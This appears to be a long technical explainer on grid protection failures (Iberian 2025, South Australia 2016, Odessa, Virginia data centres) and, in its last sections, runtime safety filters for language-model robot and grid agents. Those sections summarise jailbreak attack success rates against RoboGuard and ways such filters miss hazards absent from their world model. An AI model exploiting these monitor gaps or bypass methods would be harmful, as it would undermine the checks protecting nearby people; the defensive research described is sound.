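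Published totals for the lost generation differ mainly because they cover different periods and plants. The panel's three groups of trips add up to 2,010 MW. *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* (Rouco, 2026) reports a Spanish government committee's total of 1,635 MW. For the last group, the committee listed only 550 MW in Seville, whereas the panel's 928 MW covers five provinces. Balkan Green Energy News' *Blackout in Spain, Portugal started with 2,200 MW power production loss* uses ENTSO-E's initial estimate. Power Magazine's total of more than 2.5 GW starts at 12:32:00, so it includes losses before the Granada trip. The final report's incident classification, reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), gives more than 3,000 MW for the trips from 12:33:16, which probably includes plants that disconnected during the collapse.

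Rouco points out that Spanish planning rules required the grid to withstand a sudden loss of 3,000 MW. The grid should therefore have survived the loss of 2,010 MW if the only problem had been a shortage of generation.

### Why load shedding could not stop the cascade

The panel found that the defence plans of both countries operated as designed but could not stop the blackout "due to its overvoltage nature". The frequency relays responded about a second after the third group of plants had disconnected, and the lines to France opened two seconds later.

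Disconnecting customers can also raise the voltage further. Their motors stop absorbing reactive power, and the lines that supplied them absorb less of it because they carry less current. The scheme may even disconnect generation. If the homes on a local line use 10 MW and their solar panels produce 12 MW, disconnecting that line takes 2 MW away from the grid.

It is less certain whether load shedding made this blackout worse. The panel established that overvoltages were widespread before and during the load shedding, according to Albustami and Taha's summary of the final report. Its diagram of root causes includes a loss of reactive power absorption by both customers and generators, but does not show how much of that loss was due to load shedding.

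EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) goes further. EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, observes that load shedding tends to worsen overvoltage and speed up the collapse in grids with too little voltage control. This observation is not a finding about 28 April, because it comes from a chapter on defence plans in general, which EPRI says it wrote "without specific reference to the Iberian event". Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies whose plants were part of the dispute, paid for the review and supplied much of its data. The physics is standard, though, so the funding is not a good reason to reject the general point.

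According to Bialek, a power engineer at Imperial College London, load shedding during the blackout removed reactive absorption, which raised the voltage and caused more generators to trip. Albustami and Taha's simulation shows the same sequence on a synthetic grid. Load shedding disconnected 6.6 GW of demand in half a second, the voltage at the plants rose to 31% above nominal, and the ten remaining renewable plants disconnected. All 15 variations they tabulate include load shedding, so the simulation does not show that the grid would have survived without it. The frequency was already falling fast, and would have fallen faster without load shedding.

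### Relays that protected plants from the grid

The first monitors to act that day, before the frequency relays, were overvoltage relays, which disconnect a plant when the voltage could damage its equipment. Each relay measures the voltage at one point and usually trips after a set delay. Disconnecting is a good fallback for the plant because it protects the equipment, but the relay does not account for what happens to the voltage at other plants.

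The grid needed the plants that were disconnecting. Just before the voltage rose, wind and solar plants in southern Spain were absorbing 2.3 GVAr of reactive power, according to the panel's figures in Albustami and Taha. The connected shunt reactors were absorbing 1.3 GVAr and the conventional power stations only 0.07 GVAr. If one plant disconnects because of a fault in its own equipment, the others can compensate, but when high voltage affects many plants at once, each relay that disconnects its plant to protect it makes the next relay more likely to trip.

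Albustami and Taha removed the relays from their simulated grid to test how much they mattered. With the relays, the area separated from its neighbours after 19 seconds and collapsed. Without them, a growing oscillation caused it to separate after 84 seconds, and it then survived on its own. The simulation leaves out equipment damage, so it does not support removing the relays from real plants. In another run, the plants kept their relays but adjusted their reactive power in response to the voltage, and none of the large plants tripped.

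### A margin of 0 to 5 kV

Spain's voltage limits left little room between normal operation and disconnection. Its rules allowed the 400 kV network to reach 435 kV at times, whereas the harmonised European range ends at 420 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service, so the margin was zero for some plants and 5 kV for others.

The voltage near Granada rose by 16 to 17 kV in about a minute, a rate that would use up a 5 kV margin in about 18 seconds. Rouco calculates that the voltage was rising by 70 kV per minute at the end, which would use up the same margin in about 4 seconds. Operators had to decide to connect a shunt reactor manually, and the switching took time. Only 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators could not connect the rest in time.

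Some relays acted before the voltage reached these limits. Just before the Granada trip, the 400 kV network was at 417.9 kV, about 4% above nominal. The relay measured the voltage on the 220 kV side of the transformer, where the transformer's fixed setting made the voltage higher relative to nominal. It tripped at 10% above nominal, without a delay. An accurate reading on the operators' screens could therefore suggest that the plant was far from disconnecting when the relay, also measuring correctly, was about to trip.

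Voltage in Spain exceeded 110% of nominal for 16 seconds. This was not a violation under the official incident scale, which counts only periods of more than 30 seconds.

A short relay delay could help a great deal if the grid has controls fast enough to act within it. *The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) calculates how much reactive reserve a grid needs for a given delay. The method allows the voltage to cross a relay's threshold as long as it falls again before the delay ends. On a standard test grid with relays that trip after 0.05 seconds, even 300 MVAr from the fastest equipment left one case unprotected. With a delay of 0.16 seconds, 48 MVAr was enough, because the plants' own controls, which respond after 0.1 seconds, could act in time.

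Across four simulated grids and 108 disturbances, these corrections prevented all 1,363 trips that otherwise occurred in the first two seconds. The simulated relays reset as soon as the voltage fell below the threshold, but many real relays reset only at a lower value, such as 98% of the threshold. A relay set at 440 kV would then reset at 431 kV, so under Spain's rules the voltage could return to the permitted range while the relay's timer kept running. Albustami and colleagues find that this difference can affect the required reserve as much as the delay does.

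### Reactive reserves and inertia

The panel's simulations indicate that larger reactive reserves could have prevented the cascade. The panel concluded that manual control was too slow in the last 38 seconds and that only equipment that responds automatically to voltage could have limited the voltage rise. The amount of reserve needed is harder to determine because, according to Albustami and Taha, the panel's static models reproduced only 3 to 4 kV of the 16 to 17 kV rise near Granada.

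Early public debate focused on inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, which slows changes in frequency. Solar panels do not naturally provide it. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that Iberia would have lost synchronism "even with significantly higher inertia values". The generators that kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe were tripping in a cascade because the voltage was too high, and more inertia would not have lowered it.

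Wang, Montanari and Motter (2026), in *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate*, accept that high voltage started the cascade but argue that inertia and weak links with France affected how far it spread. In their simulations, quadrupling Iberia's inertia slowed the frequency disturbance to 36% of its original speed, and adding ten lines across the French border also reduced the disturbance. The simulations follow the frequency after a loss of 1,916 MW. They support the claim that a stronger grid would have coped better with that loss, but they do not test whether rising voltage would have disconnected more plants anyway. The panel's conclusion is therefore the better guide to this blackout, while the proposals of Wang and colleagues may be more useful against a sudden loss of generation at normal voltage.

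### Signs in the preceding days

Rouco describes unusual voltage swings before the blackout, with changes of tens of kilovolts within minutes on 22 and 24 April. On the morning of the 28th, high voltage had already disconnected some customers around 10:30, according to EPRI, and operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage.

Albustami and Taha propose a tool to check in advance which events could trip the relays. On their simulated grid, it identified a rapid cut in renewable output as dangerous before any plant had tripped. It assessed 74 possible events in under four minutes, which is fast enough for a warning half an hour ahead but not for a response during the cascade. The tool needs the voltage at each relay. With only the voltages on the transmission network, it had too little data to assess 98% of the plants on their test grids. A Spanish control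 room would have needed better measurements from the plants as well as better software.

### Defence plans that respond to voltage

In its voluntary recommendations, the panel said that defence plans should detect rapid voltage changes and respond before the existing safeguards fail. It also said that load shedding should avoid local lines that are exporting solar power, and that operators should see in real time how much demand and generation each line carries. To address the causes directly, it recommended automatic switching of shunt reactors, renewable plants that respond to voltage, checks of relay settings, and a 420 kV limit in Spain.

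A new trigger would not be enough, because the standard fallbacks have the wrong effect when the voltage is high.

| Action | Effect on a low frequency | Effect on a high voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect customers | helps | usually makes it worse |
| Disconnect plants that absorb reactive power | makes it worse | makes it worse |
| Connect shunt reactors | little direct effect | helps |
| Charge large batteries at full power | makes it worse | helps |

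EPRI suggests charging batteries and switching shunt reactors to counter overvoltage. Charging batteries could have helped at 12:32:30, when the frequency was still normal, but would have deepened the power shortage at 12:33:19. Shunt reactors do not have this drawback. EPRI reports that France switches about half of its comparable equipment automatically. In Sweden in 2022, 35 such devices switched in quick succession during a seven-second fault and helped to prevent a collapse. However, a badly coordinated scheme could swing the voltage too far the other way.

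### Who was responsible

The panel declined to assign liability, and the parties emphasise different parts of the evidence. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says the disconnections that triggered the incident were incorrect because the voltage had not reached the range in which plants may disconnect. The panel's findings partly support this. Many relay settings did not meet the requirements or the needs of the system, and several large conventional generators provided the required voltage support less than 75% of the time.

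The power companies blame the operator's planning. Rouco's study, which Endesa and Iberdrola commissioned, estimates that the grid near Seville could lose only 1,268 MW of renewable generation before the voltage rose uncontrollably. Running the same power stations as on 30 April, when five gas-fired units were connected in Andalusia, would have raised that margin to 2,758 MW, and reversing the operator's switching between 12:00 and 12:30 would have raised it to 2,964 MW. Both figures exceed the 2,010 MW that tripped. However, they come from a model reconstructed with the companies' data, and the second does not account for the oscillations that the switching was meant to stop.

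Regulators also played a part in the blackout. UKERC, a British energy research centre, notes that Red Eléctrica had asked for rules requiring renewable plants to help control voltage and was still waiting for approval. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the political argument was mostly about renewable energy and Spain's plan to close its nuclear plants. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). Portugal's experience supports his view, since the country required its renewable plants to help control voltage and had no generator trips until Spain's cascade was well under way.

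In April 2026, Spain's competition and markets regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica for alleged "very serious" infringements and against power companies for alleged "serious" ones, according to Bialek.

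## Grid equipment that behaved differently from its model

Grid operators can check their models against real failures more easily than most engineers who rely on runtime monitors. Before a wind farm or power station connects, its owner must give the operator a model of the plant. Recorders on the network later capture how the real plant responds to disturbances. Operators use these models to decide how much power a line may carry and whether load shedding would work, so an error in a plant's model can make the grid's automatic protection look better in simulation than it is.

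Most disturbances are brief. When lightning strikes a line, relays usually disconnect it within about a tenth of a second, but until then the voltage dips over a wide area. Plants should stay connected during the dip. Engineers call this riding through the fault. A heavy spinning generator does this largely because of its physical properties. Solar farms and most modern wind turbines depend on inverters, power electronics whose software determines how they respond.

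### A limit on voltage dips in South Australia

On 28 September 2016, tornadoes damaged three transmission lines in South Australia, and the resulting faults caused six voltage dips within two minutes. *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the final report of the market operator, AEMO, explains that the wind turbines rode through the dips until many of them reached a software limit on the number of dips, which the operator hadn't known about. Five wind farms tolerated two dips in two minutes, and three others tolerated five. At the next dip, most of their turbines disconnected or stopped. A ninth wind farm had no such limit, but its output fell to zero during a dip and recovered slowly. Together, the nine wind farms lost 456 MW in less than seven seconds.

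The missing power came from neighbouring Victoria through the Heywood interconnector, where the flow rose to about 890 MW. The two grids could not stay synchronised at that flow, so a relay opened the connection, as designed. South Australia's remaining generators disconnected about half a second later, and 850,000 customers lost power.

None of the models the owners had submitted included the dip counter. According to AEMO's simulations, South Australia would have stayed connected to Victoria if the eight wind farms had ridden through all six dips, even with the loss of a fourth line and another 200 MW of wind generation.

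The counter was meant to protect turbines from repeated dips, which strain their mechanical parts and heat their resistors. But the settings were stricter than the equipment needed. After the blackout, the owners raised the limit of two dips to at least six, and the limit of five to 20.

### Load shedding at 6 Hz per second

South Australia had lost the interconnector after sudden losses of generation three times before, and load shedding had prevented a blackout each time. AEMO's comparison shows what had changed:

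| Date | Generation lost | Energy stored in spinning generators | Did load shedding prevent a blackout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 1999 | 520 MW | 10,693 MW·s | yes |
| 8 March 2004 | 480 MW | 7,617 MW·s | yes |
| 14 March 2005 | 465 MW | 11,127 MW·s | yes |
| 28 September 2016 | 456 MW | 3,000 MW·s | no |

The 2016 loss was the smallest of the four, but fewer conventional generators were running, so the grid had much less stored energy. The frequency fell at about 6 Hz per second, twice the rate that load shedding could reliably handle. The relays began to act at 49 Hz, and generators were allowed to disconnect below 47 Hz. At that rate, the frequency falls from 49 Hz to 47 Hz in a third of a second. Each stage of load shedding needed 0.15 to 0.25 seconds to measure the frequency and open its circuit breakers, so the later stages had almost no time to work.

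The wind farm models left out a mechanism, whereas in the load shedding scheme a familiar variable went outside the range the scheme could handle. Faster relays might not have been enough. AEMO calculated that even if the scheme had disconnected 60% of demand in time, the other 800 MW or so would probably have been too much for the remaining generators.

AEMO also simulated a much faster scheme. In several cases, disconnecting so much demand at once raised the voltage enough to trip generators. Engineers had identified this side effect of load shedding eight years before the Iberian blackout.

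### Solar farms that tripped during distant faults

Six weeks before the South Australian blackout, the Blue Cut fire in southern California caused faults on transmission lines, and the grid lost about 1,200 MW of solar output. Some inverters misread the distorted voltage as a severe fall in frequency and tripped. Others stopped supplying current while the voltage was low, although in planning models they kept supplying it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, investigated and sent recommendations to the industry. Similar events followed in California in 2017, twice in 2018, and in 2020.

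The first widespread loss of this kind in Texas came on 9 May 2021. NERC and Texas RE's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) describes how a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired power station near Odessa. Relays cleared the resulting fault within a twentieth of a second, and the station lost 192 MW. Solar farms up to 200 miles away lost 1,112 MW because their own protection and controls reduced their output, although the fault had not cut any of them off from the grid.

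The standard in force specified the voltages and frequencies at which a plant's protection must not trip, measured where the plant connects to the grid. But the inverters also contained protection that responded to conditions at their own terminals, and some of these limits were hard-coded. Other inverters tripped because a fault shifted the grid's voltage wave too abruptly for their phase-locked loops, the software that follows the wave's timing. Auditors checked documents about the protection settings instead of how the plants performed, so a plant could pass the audit and still trip when it should have stayed connected. Several owners could not identify what equipment their settings protected, and said they had chosen the settings to comply with the standard.

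In June 2022, another fault near Odessa affected many of the same plants. The Texas grid operator ERCOT's *Odessa 2 Update* (2022) lists the cause at each plant in both years. Plant B lost 150 MW in 2021 because its inverters lost track of the voltage wave. The owner disabled the function that had tripped them, but in 2022 the plant lost 133 MW because a different function reacted to a sudden jump in the wave's timing. The manufacturer then recommended raising this function's threshold from 15 to 35 degrees or switching it off. Another site lost 64 MW in 2021 because of high voltage, and nobody had corrected the problem by June 2022. It lost 56 MW that month because of the jump in timing, as Plant B did.

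The 2022 event involved roughly 1,700 MW of solar and similar plants. According to Shattuck, in *Why Aren’t We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?*, none of their models could reproduce how the plants had behaved during the fault. Shattuck was an engineer at NERC and knew the investigations well, but the finding covers only plants that were investigated because they had reduced their output unexpectedly. If a model had predicted such a trip before the plant connected, the operator could have demanded a correction, and the plant might never have been investigated. The finding means that studies based on these models could not have predicted this event, but it does not show that every solar farm's model is wrong.

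### How a wrong model passes routine tests

Operators seldom cause faults to test a plant, because this could damage equipment or endanger the grid. In Australia, owners mostly confirmed their models by comparing them with recordings of unplanned faults, which usually occur one at a time. If a wind farm's model matched the recordings of 50 separate faults, a version with a dip counter would match them equally well, because the counter does nothing until the third dip. A monitor that scored the predictions of the model without the counter would also have rated it highly until the day of the blackout.

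Planning studies also simplify the voltage, because standard planning software calculates something close to the average across a transmission line's three phases. If a fault lowers one phase to 60% of its normal voltage and leaves the others at 100%, the average is about 87%. A turbine that switches to ride-through mode when any phase falls below 85% will respond, but a simulated turbine that uses the average won't. AEMO found this kind of error at the Waterloo wind farm, where the real turbines entered ride-through mode six times and the planning model never did.

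A more detailed model of Waterloo represented each phase and correctly reproduced the response to one voltage dip. During the next dip, the simulated voltage stayed just above the threshold while the real voltage fell just below it. This error of a fraction of a percent put the model in the wrong mode. A routine test with a deeper or shallower dip would not have revealed the problem. Simulating every turbine separately would help, but AEMO considers this practically impossible for a large grid with hundreds of turbines.

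NERC and Texas RE argue that sufficiently detailed studies should have found all the problems at Odessa before the plants connected. This is reasonable for a known trip function, which engineers can include in a simulation. In South Australia, such studies would have helped only if the manufacturers had disclosed the counter or someone had thought to test several dips in a row.

### Models that match each other but not the plant

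A model can also become wrong after the operator accepts it, because owners change settings. For example, the repairs at Odessa included disabling a trip function, which makes the plant more reliable but leaves its registered model out of date until someone updates it.

NERC (2025) measured how common such differences are. It asked plant owners for the settings installed in the field and compared them with the models for 150 plants. The table gives the share of cases in which the settings matched the models.

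| Setting | Field setting agrees with the owner's model file | Field setting agrees with the model of the whole grid |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to frequency changes | 87% | 87% |
| Strength of its response to low frequency | 41% | 46% |
| Frequency at which that response begins | 42% | 35% |
| Voltage at which low-voltage ride-through begins | 38% | 27% |
| Voltage at which high-voltage ride-through begins | 52% | 37% |

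For the two voltage thresholds, the model data that owners typed into NERC's form agreed with their model files in 93% and 95% of cases. A check that compared only these two sources would have found few problems, although both often differed from the settings in the field. The percentages do not show how large the differences were, and some of the differences could be reporting errors. Many owners had to ask manufacturers or consultants for their own plants' settings, and NERC extended the deadline by two months because so few had replied.

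About two-thirds of the protection settings did not use the inverters' full capability. Some margin is necessary to protect equipment, but owners could probably prevent many trips without replacing hardware, as in South Australia. NERC counted ten large disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-based plants unexpectedly reduced their output. The losses totaled nearly 15,000 MW, about two-thirds of it between 2020 and 2024.

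In 2025, the US energy regulator FERC approved three standards that address many of these gaps. PRC-029 requires inverter-based plants to ride through specified disturbances, so an owner can no longer comply just by documenting relay settings. PRC-028 requires recording equipment, and PRC-030 requires owners to investigate unexpected losses of output. The requirements take effect in stages, and owners of older plants can claim exemptions for documented hardware limitations. Even after the standards apply in full, plants may trip in ways their models omit, but operators should have better recordings and more authority to demand corrections.

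### What engineers learn by replaying a disturbance

After the South Australian blackout, AEMO simulated it with its existing models. These lacked the dip counter, so engineers had to disconnect the simulated wind farms by hand at the recorded times. The simulation then closely reproduced the flow on the interconnector and the separation from Victoria. This supports AEMO's conclusions about the rest of the grid but does not validate the wind farm models, because the engineers had supplied the missing behaviour themselves. The wind farms' owners and manufacturers explained that behaviour.

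The comparison also revealed a modelling error that had not caused the blackout. During each dip, the wind farms' real output fell further than in the models and took longer to recover. The ninth wind farm took up to nine seconds, whereas its model recovered almost instantly. As a result, the limits on the Heywood interconnector had been too high in some conditions, and a single fault might have separated the grids. AEMO planned to lower the limits for periods of high wind output.

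The new dip settings had their first serious test on 3 March 2017, when three severe faults occurred within two seconds. All the wind farms that had previously tolerated only two dips stayed connected. With the old settings, some or all of their turbines would probably have disconnected. Other wind farms could still disconnect after repeated faults, because they tolerated ten dips in 30 minutes and the network had once recorded 11 faults in that time. AEMO thought it unlikely that every fault would be severe enough to count as a dip at every wind farm.

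### Data centres that disconnected in Virginia

Customers' equipment can also count voltage dips. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in Virginia. Modern Power Systems explains that automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line, and that each attempt on a line that is still faulty causes another dip. About 1,500 MW of demand, mostly from data centres, disconnected from the grid and switched to backup power. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls the data centres' protection "3 strikes you're out". NERC's *Incident Review Large Load Loss* notes that grid operators had not anticipated the disconnection.

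The loss of demand raised both the frequency and the voltage. Neither reached a dangerous level, although operators had to bring the voltage down.

A loss of similar size followed in the same area in February 2025. On 22 July 2026, a fault on another 230 kV line caused about 3,800 MW of load to switch to backup power, the largest such event that the regional grid operator PJM had experienced. The load switched because the data centres probably failed to ride through the voltage dip (Wharton, 2026, *Dominion Load Transfer Event*). PJM brought supply and demand back into balance, within its limits, in nine minutes (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*). NERC (2026) has also reviewed cryptocurrency mines that cut their demand during ordinary faults.

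NERC responded to the 2024 event mainly with research and advice. It set up a task force in August 2024, published a paper on the risks in July 2025, and then issued a recommendation on how large loads should connect and operate, as Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation* describes. A Level 2 recommendation can require companies to report information, but not to follow the advice. In March 2025, Bauer still listed as open questions whether large loads should have to register with NERC and whether its standards should cover them.

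The data centres' owners have less reason to act than the grid operator, because their servers kept running and, from their point of view, the protection worked. Power Magazine argues that the industry was slow to see a problem because the effects on the grid do not appear in a data centre's event log. The overvoltage relays at Spanish power plants created the same conflict between the owners' interests and the grid operator's.

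The solar failures recurred for a similar reason. Owners in Texas knew NERC's guidelines but often did not follow them, and operators had little power to demand changes after signing a connection agreement. In South Australia, AEMO restricted the output of the affected wind farms from 3 October 2016, five days after the blackout, and lifted the restriction only when the owners had raised their dip limits. This gave the owners a financial reason to change the settings quickly. A similar rule could limit how much power data centres draw until they show that they can ride through several dips in a row.

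## How symbolic action filters for AI agents work

Language models can propose plans for robots and switching operations for power grids, but nobody can verify a language model in advance. A symbolic action filter checks each proposed action before it takes effect. It translates the action into logical statements or equations and tests them against explicit rules and a model of the surroundings. This is a form of runtime assurance, but for robots the model of the surroundings describes people, rooms and objects instead of speeds and forces. Software has to build much of that description from camera images and text.

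### One action, step by step

Suppose the designer of a warehouse robot has given it one rule: never drive into an area where there is a person. An operator asks the robot to fetch a toolbox from the loading bay. The steps below follow the design of RoboGuard, a filter that Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues tested on a wheeled robot in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025).

1. The robot's mapping software maintains a scene graph, which lists areas and objects and records which areas connect and which objects are where. It contains a corridor, a loading bay, a workshop and one person, who is in the loading bay.
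2. A language model that never receives the operator's instructions applies the rule to the graph. It writes a constraint in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The constraint G(¬goto(loading_bay)) means that the robot must not go to the loading bay at any step.
3. The planner, which is also a language model, proposes goto(corridor), goto(loading_bay), inspect(toolbox). Each command, together with its destination or object, is a predicate that is true at the step where the robot executes it.
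4. The checker converts the constraint into an automaton, here a small machine with the states "satisfied" and "violated". The command goto(corridor) leaves it in "satisfied". The command goto(loading_bay) moves it to "violated", and no later step can move it back.
5. The filter blocks the plan. Some filters also tell the planner why and ask for a new one.

This verdict is correct. The planner then suggests fetching another toolbox from the workshop. The graph contains nobody in the workshop, so no constraint applies to going there, and the filter allows the plan. But a mechanic is kneeling behind a pallet there, out of the camera's view.

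| Area | People in the scene graph | People actually there | Constraint | Verdict on going there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0 | 0 | none | allowed, correct |
| Loading bay | 1 | 1 | never go | blocked, correct |
| Workshop | 0 | 1 | none | allowed, wrong |

Every logical step was valid, so a better theorem prover would have produced the same result. A separate braking monitor with its own laser is worth keeping because it might still stop the robot before it reaches the mechanic.

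RoboGuard behaved in a similar way on the real robot. In one test, the operator told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The robot's graph was empty at first, so RoboGuard generated no constraints and let it explore. Because the mapping software detected a person in time, RoboGuard could then generate a constraint that kept the robot away.

### Test results for robot filters

In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) added an early filter of this kind, the "safety chip", to a robot planner based on GPT-4. People state constraints in English, for example that the robot must close the fridge after opening it. GPT-4 translates them into temporal logic, and experts check the formulas. If the planner proposes an action that would break a constraint, the filter blocks the action and explains the violation.

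The researchers tested the chip on 20 simulated household tasks with up to five constraints each. A planner given the constraints only as text obeyed them in 56% of runs. With the filter and expert-checked formulas, it obeyed them in every run. On a real Spot robot with up to ten constraints, the figures were 34% and 100%. However, a run counted as safe if it never entered a state that the automaton forbids, which the filter is designed to prevent. The simulator also supplied the true position and state of every object, and the test on the real robot assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures. The results show that the software enforces its rules and that a planner given the same rules as text often breaks them.

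Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard against deliberate attacks. They chose seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit, and worded the request for each in ten ways. They tried every request in three kinds of environment, which gave 210 trials per attack method. With prompts designed to bypass the planner's safety training, 92.3% of attacks succeeded without the filter and 2.3% with it. When the attacker could read the filter's internal state, the rate rose to 5.2%. The robot still completed all the harmless tasks. On the real robot, none of the 35 harmful requests succeeded with the filter, so the true success rate could be as high as 8% at 95% confidence.

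These are strong results against malicious instructions, but they provide little evidence about objects missing from the filter's model. The simulated environments were scene graphs, which the researchers varied by adding and removing objects. The filter received the same graph, so the environment could not contain a danger that the model lacked. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate world model and that a badly compromised one would cause safety failures.

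*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing simpler rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when a robot is about to pour a liquid, the software checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, and stops the robot if it isn't. Without rules, a simulated household robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks, depending on the category. With them, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, so the test shows that the language can express known hazards.

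Under the pouring rule, the robot won't pour water on an object that nobody has listed, so an omission from the list causes a needless stop instead of an accident. In the warehouse example, an omission from the graph lets the robot act. But the pouring rule checks only the target, so if a houseplant is standing on a laptop, the robot may water the plant and ruin the laptop.

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses missing information more directly. Many planning systems treat any fact absent from their database as false, so they treat a workshop as empty if no person is listed there. The paper's filter treats such a fact as unknown. It can return "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown", and it asks the user when the result is "unknown". In household tests, the robot took no hazardous actions and met 77.3% of the goal conditions. The main test supplied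 a correct description of each scene, but in a small additional test, the system questioned the user when an object was left out.

That is the right response, but it is hard to apply everywhere. If the warehouse filter required proof that an area was empty, it would keep the robot out of the workshop until the camera had checked behind the pallet. It would also require the same check for every other pallet, cupboard and doorway, so the designer has to decide which unknown facts justify stopping the robot.

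### Errors in the rules

A language model can also translate a rule wrongly. When experts did not check the formulas, the safety chip's safety rate fell from 100% to 84% in navigation tasks and to 94% in object-handling tasks. RoboGuard's remaining failures came from inappropriate or missing constraints, often where the meaning was subtle. For example, a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In an office-building test, 4.3% of attacks succeeded. The rate rose to 12.8% without step-by-step reasoning by the language model, and to 25.7% when its output was also more random.

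Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to write AgentSpec rules. For household hazards, they report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, which would mean the rules stopped about seven in ten hazardous tasks. Elsewhere, the paper gives 95.56% as the share of hazardous tasks stopped, so the figures are hard to reconcile. One rule failed to identify a kettle full of wine as unsafe to heat, and another banned all pouring, even onto plants. For self-driving cars, the generated rules prevented five of eight traffic violations. A rule for fog and rain limited speed only in the fast lane.

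Current language models would probably make fewer of these mistakes than GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1 did. Experts can also check fixed rules before anyone uses them. Wu and colleagues had a language model draft rules from safety documents and cite the sentences it relied on. An expert then accepted, corrected or rejected each draft, which produced 92 approved rules in two days. An expert could not review RoboGuard's constraints this way, because the software writes new ones as the robot's surroundings change.

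### Commands that hide what the robot will do

Even a correct rule can fail if the command leaves out part of the action. Suppose the only route to the laboratory leads through a construction area that the robot must not enter. The plan contains only goto(laboratory), which breaks no rule, so the checker accepts it. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by expanding each command into the areas the robot will pass through before the checker tests the plan.

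They built 12 plans with hidden hazards of this kind. The checker accepted all of them as written and rejected all of them after expansion. They then ran 14 cases with a real language-model planner and RoboGuard's unmodified checker:

- It wrongly accepted two unsafe plans.
- It correctly blocked two unsafe plans.
- It correctly accepted five safe plans.
- It returned no verdict on five plans, because the planner's "inspect" command had a different format from the one the checker expected.

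The researchers designed these cases to expose the problem, so the numbers do not measure how often it would occur in practice. The five format errors matter because a filter has to block the action when it has no verdict, and that behaviour needs testing too.

Expansion reveals only hazards that are already in the graph, and it works only if the robot follows the predicted route. If two routes are equally short and one crosses the construction area, the filter has to check both or force the robot to take the safe one. Das and colleagues note that an outdated graph or a missing connection can invalidate the result.

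A filter's model may also leave out a whole category of failure. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave simulated cars faulty commands to skip checkpoints, enter restricted zones or waste their remaining fuel. Monitors that predicted only collisions and similar driving risks detected none of these faults in 108 runs each. When checkpoints, zones and fuel were added to the model, the monitor detected faults in 59% of runs, and the share of successful missions rose from 44% to 73%. The missing category was easy to add because Tsai and Hariri had chosen the faults themselves.

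### Errors in the description of the scene

To build a scene graph, software must turn uncertain measurements into definite statements. An image detector might report a 45% chance that a shape behind the pallet is a person. If the threshold for adding a person to the graph is 50%, the graph will contain nobody, and later steps can't use the 45% estimate. Errors at this step limit the whole system, however good the filter's logic is. If the detector misses one person in 50, and a robot receives 100 requests a day to enter occupied areas, the filter will wrongly allow about two of them.

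*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) shows how much can depend on this step. In its simulated driving experiment, all 54 scenarios ended safely when the car's controllers received the true state of the road, but only nine did when a learned perception system supplied the state. Adding a module that corrects the perception output using bounds estimated from data made 33 of the other 45 scenarios safe. In the remaining 12, the perception errors fell outside those bounds. The controllers were not symbolic filters, but a filter that received the same wrong information would have the same problem.

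If the errors are random, designers can replace a firm guarantee with a probability, as the review *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains. For example, a rule might require a 99% chance that the robot stays clear of a pallet whose position it has measured imprecisely. This handles uncertainty about objects in the model, but it does not help with the mechanic behind the pallet, because the model contains no position for him.

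A correct graph can also become outdated. The caregiving robot in *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) takes about three seconds to build its scene graph and constraints, and does so once for each skill, such as feeding someone. A faster detector, which takes only 4 milliseconds, looks for people throughout the movement. This division is sensible because people move more than furniture does. But if someone puts down a cup of hot tea during the movement, the robot may have no constraint for it until the next skill begins.

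Shields for software that learns by trial and error need a similar translation. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a tool that computes a shield from a model and connects it to standard training software. The user has to supply the model and a function that converts each observation into one of the model's states. The test environments are small grid puzzles, and the software generates each model from the program that defines the puzzle, so the two match. A designer cannot generate a model of a warehouse this way.

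### Power-flow checks for grid agents

Engineers already have formal models of power grids, so a filter can simulate a proposed action before anyone carries it out. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a language model that plans how to correct overloads and similar violations. Other software runs the plan on a copy of the network, then reanalyzes it to check that the plan solved the problem without creating a new one. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) rates this safety check as only partial. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a model to propose which lines to open during wildfire shutoffs, in a format that existing grid software can check.

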